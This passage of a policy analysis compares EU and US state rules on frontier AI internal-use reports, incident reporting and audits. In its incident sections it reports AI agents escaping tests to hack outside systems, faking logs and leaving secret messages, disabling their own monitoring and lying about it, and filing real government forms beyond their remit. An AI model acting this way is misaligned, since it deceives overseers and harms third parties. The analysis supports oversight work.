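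### Whether the EU rules apply before release

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo calls this an open question and sets out arguments on both sides.

The difficulty comes from the Act's distinction between models and systems. A system is a model plus the software and tools that let it do something useful. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models, not systems. So even if the Act covers an internal system, the Code's duties don't automatically apply.

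Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, may close this gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument that the Act covers models used internally, because a model needs surrounding software before it can edit code or run experiments. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

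However, the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, and models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer might argue that any of these exceptions covers an internal coding model.

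Pistillo reads the research exceptions narrowly. He separates scientific from product research by the scale and purpose of the work, an approach he borrows from EU chemicals law. A small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would probably count as scientific, while a general-purpose model that makes the company's next product cheaper to train would not. This seems right for the clearest cases. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial successor is also hard to call inessential to a product. But Pistillo admits that the boundary is blurred, because research into how models work may later improve the products.

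Whether Recital 97 applies could change a report's due date by weeks. If Anthropic's staff in Europe had used Mythos Preview from 24 February and the recital applied, the Model Report would have been due by that day. If the recital did not apply, the report would not have been due until the model reached the European market, if it ever did. For models that stay inside a company, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the general safety framework rather than detailed Model Reports.

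Under the Code, a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories must also protect their models against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Delaney and colleagues cite these provisions as a basis for internal-use reports. The provisions are a good guide to what a report should contain, but they do not establish whether one is required for a model that never leaves the company.

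### One standard for internal-use reports

Delaney and colleagues wrote their standard, dated 27 April 2026, to serve SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all together. It asks a company for a safety case arguing that the company's internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The case must address both the threat that the model takes harmful action on its own and the threat that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with it. Either threat could lead to sabotaged research, a catastrophic attack or the theft of the model's weights.

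For each threat, the company examines means, motive and opportunity. The table gives some of the evidence that the standard suggests.

| | AI misbehaviour | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Means:** is the ability there? | Tests of hacking and AI research; share of the company's own engineering tasks that the model can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
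| **Motive:** is there an inclination to cause harm? | Behaviour when the model appears to be unmonitored; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour during internal use | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged as a concern |
| **Opportunity:** could the harm happen undetected? | The model's permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; how often monitors catch bad actions | Number of people with access to each version; logging; rules requiring several people to approve sensitive actions |

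As in other safety cases, arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm are likely to fail first. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are stronger if testers regularly try to defeat the controls, for example by giving a model a harmful goal and seeing whether the monitors stop it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important, since a very capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

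Under the standard, companies should give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, acknowledge uncertainty and explain any missing evidence. Full test methods go in a technical annex. Material on insiders goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because a description of how the company vets staff and detects theft could help a thief. The state authorities already keep internal-use summaries confidential, but the separate annex also lets a company publish its account of AI misbehaviour without the sensitive part, and lets an agency restrict that part to fewer officials.

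### Three cases

A company decides when to report by working through three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any system the company has released to the public? It may do so because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or learned in a new way that makes harmful goals harder to rule out. If not, the standard requires nothing further.
2. Has something invalidated the previous safety case? The answer is yes if there was no previous case, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased, or if there has been a serious unforeseen incident. The company then has 14 days to send an update, which is comprehensive if the old case has largely failed and targeted if only part of it has.
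3. If the old case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company sends a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the last one.

| Case | Higher risk than public systems? | Old safety case invalid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable model | Yes | Yes, because its means have increased | Comprehensive update within 14 days |
| Version of a public model without safety filters | Yes | Partly, unless the old case covered such versions | Targeted update within 14 days, mostly in the confidential annex |
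| One minor new tool for a model already assessed | The tool alone doesn't change the answer | No | Possible mention in the next quarterly report |

If Anthropic had followed this standard for Mythos Preview and counted from 24 February, its update would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. Under the quarterly default, a company that had last filed on 1 February would not have had to file again until 1 May. The 14-day deadline is therefore the standard's most valuable addition to the state laws. It is also demanding, because careful trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous work take a long time. A company would often have to report preliminary results and correct them later.

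The version without filters has the same knowledge as the public model, so a company that looked only at capability might overlook it. The main difference is what an insider can do with it. A useful update would state how many people have access, why they need it and whether the company logs their requests. If the last safety case already covered a similar version with the same access, the company could wait for the quarterly report.

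The addition of a minor tool is the easiest change to misjudge. A calendar tool hardly matters, but a tool that lets the model change its own monitoring software clearly gives it more opportunity to cause harm and should prompt an update. Delaney and colleagues warn that small changes can add up, and use the quarterly report to cover those that don't prompt an update on their own. A company could reduce this problem by keeping a running list of changes and comparing the current system with the one it last assessed, rather than with the version before the latest change.

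### How well the standard fits the laws

The standard was meant to produce one report for several authorities, and it mostly does. The report also works for Illinois, whose law came later but requires almost the same summary. But a company that followed only the decision tree could still miss a legal duty, because the standard and the laws define their scope differently.

SB 53 uses training compute, not risk, to determine which models it covers. Suppose a company sorts its email with a model trained on twice the threshold compute but weaker than its public flagship. The decision tree would stop at the first question and require no report, but SB 53 would still require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and recommend at least a brief report on such models. That recommendation belongs in the decision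 tree itself. Conversely, a smaller but riskier model could need a report under the standard but not under the state laws.

Another weakness of the comparison with public systems is that once a company releases a more dangerous model, its internal models can be more dangerous before they need a report. The safety case also only has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. The definition of catastrophic risk in the state law, SB 53, is stricter. It excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if they can find it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a company could not ignore a weapons risk merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same help.

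How well the standard fits the EU Code depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market under the Act, which is disputed. If it does, the Model Report is due when that use begins, and an update 14 days later could be late unless the company used the Code's provision for short delays. If it does not, the standard requires a report that the Code may not. The Code also treats access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a Model Report, so a signatory should be more cautious than the standard suggests about treating a new tool as minor.

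Some risks of internal use fall outside both threats in the standard. Kwon and Casper describe a company using a powerful model to analyse its users' behaviour and emotional responses so that it can keep their attention. There is no rogue insider, and the model does what its developer wants. The use might still matter under the EU Code, which requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation.

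In most other respects, the standard calls for much more than the state laws do. It calls for a full argument with evidence, counterarguments and test methods, while the laws require a summary. Delaney and colleagues say they aim for best practice, not the legal minimum. A company can file more than the law requires, but it should think carefully before writing the standard into its safety framework, because missing the 14-day deadline could then itself break state law.

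### What companies have published

Anthropic's public reports come closest to this standard, as expected, since Delaney and colleagues based many of their recommendations on them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes training models to sabotage or deceive and then checking whether its monitoring catches them. This is strong evidence about opportunity because it tests the controls instead of just listing them, but it covers only the kinds of sabotage the researchers thought to build into the models.

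The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review before internal use began, which included checks for whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic disclosed in a separate risk update that it had accidentally trained the model against its own written reasoning, and was uncertain how much this had affected the way the model reasons. Such training may make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions, which weakens the company's case about the model's motives. A regulator would want to know about the training before relying on that reasoning.

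Delaney and colleagues think their standard goes furthest beyond current practice on insider threats. Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that stopping sophisticated insiders would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Officials would need the details in a confidential annex to judge how serious the weakness is.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions that staff used a version that was not yet final, and Google DeepMind's safety framework gives examples of safeguards for high-stakes internal use. Neither document substitutes for an internal-use report.

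The timing of Anthropic's documents shows why confidential filings are also needed. Anthropic did not publish the Mythos Preview system card until April, after the six weeks of purely internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services may have received a summary during those weeks, but outsiders cannot tell because the filing would have been confidential.

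## Incident reports

An incident report describes something that went wrong, and it can expose a mistake in earlier safety cases and risk summaries, which describe what might go wrong. If a company argued that its monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, and they missed one, it has to revise the argument. All four laws require incident reports, but they define incidents so differently that a company could have to file a report in the EU but not in California, or the other way round.

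### What counts as an incident

The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define them in the same way. Under the California Legislature's text, any of these events is one:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
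- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft to the states until someone was hurt as a result. Officials would probably learn from the news about any catastrophe large enough to meet the laws' definition. Only reports in the deception category can give them warning before anyone is harmed.

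Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The act's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition that also counts theft of weights if it causes property damage, but this definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

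The EU's term is "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

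A single death makes an incident reportable, and there is no billion-dollar threshold. The list of four harms does not mention hacking, but the EU Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Signatories should therefore treat any such breach as reportable, even if it causes none of the listed harms. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it must report a breach only if one of the four harms follows.

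A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. What counts as one depends on the definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by real-world harm, so an agent that breaks into a company's network but damages nothing has had a near miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent, without instructions to do so, does something significant that undermines the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside. Under this definition, the break-in is an incident. It would have been a near miss if a firewall had stopped the agent.

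The federal definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read, but it includes actions that involve no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Nobody hacked the model and it damaged nothing, but it had clearly acted outside the area in which it was meant to work.

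### Deadlines

| Law | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to believe so reasonably |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning enough to believe reasonably that it occurred |
| All three states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
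| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

Which law is strictest depends on the incident. New York and Illinois require a faster report than the EU after a death, but the EU requires a faster one after a power cut. The 24-hour notice goes to the police force or safety agency appropriate to the danger, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. Morrison Foerster describes it as a separate notification in Illinois, and a careful company would make both reports in every state.

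New York's two starting points could cause disputes over when the reporting period begins. Engineers may have good reason on Monday to believe that an incident has occurred, while the company's lawyers make a formal determination two weeks later. Because the law joins the two starting points with "or", a company might argue that it can count from the later date. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the reasonable-belief test with almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

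All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. As Hoefer recounts, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Even if the tip had been reportable, most of that time would not have counted under California's rule, because Anthropic had not yet discovered the tip. A developer that monitors its agents poorly thus has more time to report than one that monitors them well. Only the safety framework requirement counteracts this, since the framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents.

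### What a report contains

The states require four items in an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, so a company hacked by an AI agent could file a report itself. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

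The required items don't include the date of discovery, so an official in California who receives a report on 1 October about an incident on 1 July can't tell from them whether the report is on time.

The EU Code requires much more. The initial report must cover, as far as the company knows:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
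- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do in response;
- what the company recommends that the authorities do.

The signatory must update this report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then it must add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses.

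In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing an incident report may amend it but doesn't have to, so the official record could be one paragraph written three days after the event. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. The federal agencies' guidance covers both, including how to collect and retain evidence and check containment before agents resume work, but it is voluntary.

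The best-known investigation of 2026 shows how a company can limit an investigation by setting its terms. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. Mission Local reported that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. Their findings are valuable evidence about the agents but provide little about the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Neither the EU nor the states require them.

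### Three events of 2026

The following table applies the definitions to three other events, assuming that every law was in force and covered the model and the company. It is based on what the companies and the press have disclosed, and further facts could change some of the answers.

| Event | Three state laws | EU Code | Federal "control incident" (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | Not reportable | Arguably reportable | Yes, if nobody instructed the breach |
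| Claude models enter real systems during tests | Not reportable | Arguably reportable | Probably |
| OpenAI agents weaken their own monitoring | Arguably reportable for one agent | Not reportable | Yes |

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it falls outside the state definition unless the agent also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Under the EU Code, the dispute would be over whether the incident was "serious". The minor effects count against it, but a break-in at a government health service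 is hard to call trivial. If it qualified, OpenAI would have had five days from becoming aware of its model's involvement to tell the AI Office. None of the four laws contains a general duty to tell the victim, though the federal guidance includes coordination with affected parties.

Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

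The intrusions fall outside the definition in the state laws because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The test setting alone would not exempt them, since only the deception category has an exception for tests, and it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, not hacking exercises. Under the EU Code, the intrusions look like cyberattacks in the ordinary sense of the word. The malicious package is the strongest case because it could have reached anyone who installed it. Anthropic might reply that no serious breach resulted or, if a model was not yet on the European market, that the duty did not apply.

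In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases come closest to the states' deception category. The agent that made no false denial may not have deceived anyone. For the other agent, the Attorney General would have to show that the lie helped to subvert the monitoring and was not just a false answer given afterwards. A lie that delays repairs arguably does help. The Attorney General would also have to show that the lie materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would presumably respond with its benign explanation. The EU definition does not cover these cases, because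 weakening a monitor causes none of the listed harms, but weakening one could still oblige OpenAI to update its Model Report.

California's response to the Hugging Face hack suggests that the state reads the deception category narrowly. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's later report found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is surely a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, so either the office saw no materially increased catastrophic risk or it must not have known about the logs at the time of the hearing. If the faked logs don't qualify, one agent's false denial probably doesn't either. But the official's view does not bind a court, and the Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack.

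None of these three events clearly required a report under any of the four laws. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI may have done so because the EU's definition is broader, or out of caution.

### One form for four authorities

A developer could meet all four authorities' filing deadlines by sending one core form within two days of first reasonably suspecting that its model was involved in an incident. Two days matches the EU's shortest deadline and is one day shorter than New York's and Illinois's. When lives are in danger, the developer must send the 24-hour notice separately.

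| Core field | Who requires it |
|---|---|
| Developer, contact person and exact model version | EU, for the model |
| Start and end of the incident | States, for the date; EU, for both |
| Times of first detection, reasonable belief and filing | Nobody, but officials need them to check the deadlines |
| Plain description and chain of events | States, for the description; EU, for both |
| Harm so far and who suffered it | EU |
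| Setting: internal use, test or released product | States, for internal use |
| The model's part in the events, with evidence | EU |
| What the operator told the model to do, and any sign of outside manipulation | Nobody, but needed to apply the federal definition |
| Response so far and planned | EU |
| What is still unknown, and the date of the next update | Nobody |

Each authority then needs a short annex:

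| Authority | Addition |
|---|---|
| California | Reasons the event is a critical safety incident under SB 53 |
| New York | The same under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois | The same under SB 315, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| EU AI Office | Recommended action by the authorities; later, the four-weekly updates and the final report; copies to national authorities where appropriate |
| Police or safety agency, within 24 hours | Who is in danger, where, and what could protect them |

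The legal reasons for reporting belong in the annexes because the definitions of an incident differ between laws. A company that reports a cyberattack to the AI Office might not want the same document to imply that the attack was a critical safety incident under New York law. The facts should be identical in every report. Officials who later compare the reports will look for discrepancies, and a materially misleading account of catastrophic risk violates the state laws.

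Reports filed this early will contain some errors. The form should allow "unknown" as an answer, and the good-faith exception should protect a company whose reasonable first account turns out to be wrong. A company can still take the full 15 days in California, but it would gain little by waiting if New York already had the report.

### Near misses

California must publish its first anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. Given how the state has interpreted the definition of such incidents, the summary may be almost empty. This would not show that the models had behaved well, because the threshold might simply be high or companies might not be reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

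Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. GovAI recommends that reporting rules also cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

The basic argument for reporting near misses is statistical. If one in every 100 escapes from a test environment ends in serious harm, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 20 will. A regulator who receives only reports of harm would probably have heard nothing by then, while one who receives near-miss reports would have 20 cases to compare. Hoefer argues that such cases can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which kinds of alarming behaviour rarely lead to harm. Evaluators could then build tests around observed behaviour.

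One objection is that the authorities would receive more reports than they could review. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and its monitors block a suspicious action in one task out of 10,000, the company would have 100 possible near misses to report every day. Most would be trivial, and a small state office could easily overlook an important one.

This is a good argument against reporting every blocked action, but it doesn't justify exempting all near misses. A rule could require individual reports only where an agent reached an outside system, defeated at least one safeguard, or failed to cause harm mainly through luck. Companies could report the rest as totals by type, perhaps with their routine summaries of internal-use risk. Deciding which near misses need individual reports would require a common severity scale, which NIST, NSA and CISA list as future work. Officials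 should avoid ranking companies by their totals, because a company with better monitors will find more near misses.

The objection about self-incrimination is harder to answer. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies cannot rely on the US constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which protects only individuals. Their lawyers will therefore tend to recommend short, vague reports, or a narrow reading of what counts as a near miss.

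Confidentiality gives companies only limited protection. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but a court can still order a company to produce its copy in a lawsuit. In Illinois, the report goes to the Attorney General, who enforces the act. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them on to the state's attorney general.

GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. A workable version might bar the state from basing a penalty on a near-miss report but let it prove the same facts from other evidence. The protection would lapse if the report was late or misleading, and it would not affect claims by people the model had harmed. Some negligent companies would escape fines, but that seems acceptable for near misses, because by definition the harm did not happen and the authorities would probably not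 have heard of them otherwise. The case for protection is much weaker when an incident injures someone, because the public has a stronger interest in holding the company to account and the company already has a duty to report.

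## Third-party audits and attestations

Developers write most of the reports described so far, including the accounts of their own failures. An official who doesn't want to take a company's word needs someone else to check its claims, or at least a named person who will answer for them. Several kinds of document offer this, and people often use the terms audit, assessment, certification and attestation interchangeably for them, although the documents prove very different things.

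### Five ways to vouch for a claim

| Document | Who vouches | For what | On what evidence | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's attestation | A named executive | A particular claim by the company | The company's own records and staff | An authority, the board or the public |
| Outside evaluator's report | The evaluator | Its findings about a model, safeguard or risk argument | Its own tests and whatever the company lets it see | The company and usually the public |
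| Compliance audit | An independent auditor | Whether the company met a set of requirements | Records, interviews and checks of systems | The company, and often an authority or the public |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | That the company's system for managing AI meets the standard | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Mainly customers and business partners |
| Cryptographic attestation | The maker of a processor, through a built-in key | That a particular model or piece of software ran | A signed digital fingerprint | Anyone able to check the signature |

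Suppose a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for hacking ability. The developer then announces that outsiders tested its latest model before release and found no cause for concern. Each document in the table would support a different part of that announcement.

An officer's attestation might read, "I have seen the testers' report on this model, and they finished it before we released the model." Since 2002, US securities law has similarly required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who may face personal consequences has good reason to ask questions before signing. An attestation therefore adds accountability, but it does not provide independent verification because the evidence still comes from inside the company.

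The testers' report would support the finding that the model has little hacking ability, but it would not normally cover whether the company had kept the other promises in its framework. A compliance auditor would ask for the testers' contract, the date of their report and the release date, and conclude from these that the company had kept its promise. She would not repeat the test and might have no opinion on its quality.

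ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires them to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of their AI, review their own processes and correct faults. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. In the hacking example, a certificate would suggest that the company has an orderly process for arranging tests and acting on them. The certification body does not have to examine the particular model, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

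A cryptographic attestation is the narrowest of the five. A secure part of a processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so if the testers and the company's customers receive the same one, the company can't have tested one model and sold another. This would be useful because product names and the identifiers attached to a model's answers often don't identify a fixed system. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the test was sound, and it covers only the machines that produced it, so a company could run a different version on other machines.

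### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance from an outside check, which differ mainly in how thoroughly the accountant investigates. With reasonable assurance, the accountant gives a positive opinion, for example that a company complied with its policy in all material respects. With limited assurance, she states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the company had not complied. Accountants in the United States call the first kind of work an examination and the second a review.

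Suppose a company's framework requires two managers to approve any employee's access to a version of a model without safeguards. The company has granted access 1,000 times and skipped the approval in 50 of those cases. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of security, read the policy and look at five records. There is a 77% chance that all five would be in order. For reasonable assurance, she might check 60 records chosen at random, and the chance of missing the problem would fall below 5%. She would also want to know whether the company's list of 1,000 cases was complete, because a manager who skipped the approval may also have left the case off the list.

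Reasonable assurance still leaves some chance of error. Financial auditors sometimes miss fraud, especially when several people work together to forge records. Reasonable assurance also requires agreed criteria. An auditor can give a firm opinion on whether two managers approved each request, because everyone knows what that means, but not yet on whether a model's risk of helping a terrorist is acceptable, because there is no agreed way to measure this. An assurance level therefore applies only to a particular claim, and a company should not advertise "reasonable assurance" of its safety in general.

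Outside reviews of developers' risk arguments have mostly used lighter evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, which it could compare with its own earlier tests of Anthropic's models. This was enough to find gaps in an argument, but a reviewer who depends on what a company chooses to share is poorly placed to find anything the company hides.

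*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for this problem with four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems over a limited period. AAL-4, which is still an aspiration, means continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The scale fits AI developers better than the accountants' two levels do, because a model can change the week after an audit ends.

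### The Illinois audit

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. Advocates had also pushed for audits in the two earlier laws, but neither kept the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

A large frontier developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the Act and its own published framework. The auditor's role does not include judging whether the developer's models are safe.

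The auditor must be independent of the developer, so a subsidiary would not qualify. The Illinois General Assembly defines an affiliate to include any person under common control with the company, even through intermediaries. But the developer hires the auditor, and a firm with no ownership ties may still want to be hired again next year.

The Act also has rules on the auditor's access to the company's material. That access could be the most important part of the audit, because the authorities have no express right to see what a developer redacts. An auditor who saw only the public version of a framework, without its most sensitive passages, could hardly check whether the company had followed it.

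The auditor records her findings in a signed report. The developer must publish a summary and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The signature matters mainly because it lets officials ask a named auditor what she checked if a company's safeguards turn out not to have existed. The summary will be much less informative than the report, and the most important details for a reader are how many records the auditor examined and whether she gave a positive opinion or merely noticed nothing wrong.

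The audit requirement and the Illinois framework rule both take effect on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month will have almost no compliance with the rule to check. The auditor could instead examine how the company followed the framework it published for California. Otherwise, the first useful audit may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### How a weak framework passes

A compliance audit can only be as demanding as the promises it checks. The following two companies are invented.

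| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We assess models for severe cyber capabilities, as appropriate, before release." | Outside experts test every model. If one can solve half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges, it needs new safeguards before release. |
| What happened | Staff ran one short test. The model did alarmingly well, and executives approved the release anyway. | Experts tested 11 of 12 models, all far below the limit. The company overlooked the twelfth, a minor update. |
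| Audit result | Complied | Broke its promise once |

If both frameworks cover the ten matters in the Act and Company A's other nine passages are equally thin, the auditor has no grounds for faulting Company A. It promised only to assess the model, not to act on the result, and it did assess the model. Company B took more care and released safer models, but its published summary will look worse than Company A's.

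Company A could still get into trouble for telling the public that the model had done badly on the hacking test, but not for the release itself.

The audit would be more useful if the summary listed the promises that were too vague for the auditor to test, such as Company A's "as appropriate" commitment. Officials should also read the summary alongside the framework. Judging whether Company A's standard was good enough requires a validation report or an outside evaluator.

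### What Audit Cards found missing

Readers of an evaluator's report often can't tell how much the evaluator was able to see. This matters because finding nothing dangerous after two days with a finished product is much weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing after two months with the company's internal records.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard way to report such circumstances. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, so the paper mostly covers evaluators' reports rather than compliance audits. They drew six features from 25 earlier papers, then scored 20 evaluation reports on each feature, giving two points for a full account, one for a minimal account and zero if the report omitted it. The reports dated from 2023 to early 2025 and came from developers and outside bodies.

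| Feature | What readers should learn | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal, and when the findings will go out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The methods and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the auditors | 0.15 |
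| Review | Independent checks of the work, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |

The reports explained the tests reasonably well but the arrangements behind them poorly. Only seven described access at all and only three described integrity, all minimally. The three that mentioned integrity all came from developers (two from Google and one from Cohere). The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero on integrity, although independence is the main reason for using an outside body.

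Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that only two called for auditors to disclose the resources and access they had.

These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that admitted having no independent review, and explained why, would get full marks for that feature. The sample is also small and nearly two years old. Practice has improved since then, at least among the best-known evaluators. METR now opens its reviews by stating what the company had the right to redact, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

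### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by talking to the model. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

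Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something of this kind in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six people from METR had started work at the company, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and its terms differ considerably from Anthropic's.

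| | METR at Anthropic | Pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Agreed questions for each assessor, mostly about alignment and monitoring |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Selected models, data and records; Transluce must ask OpenAI for more |
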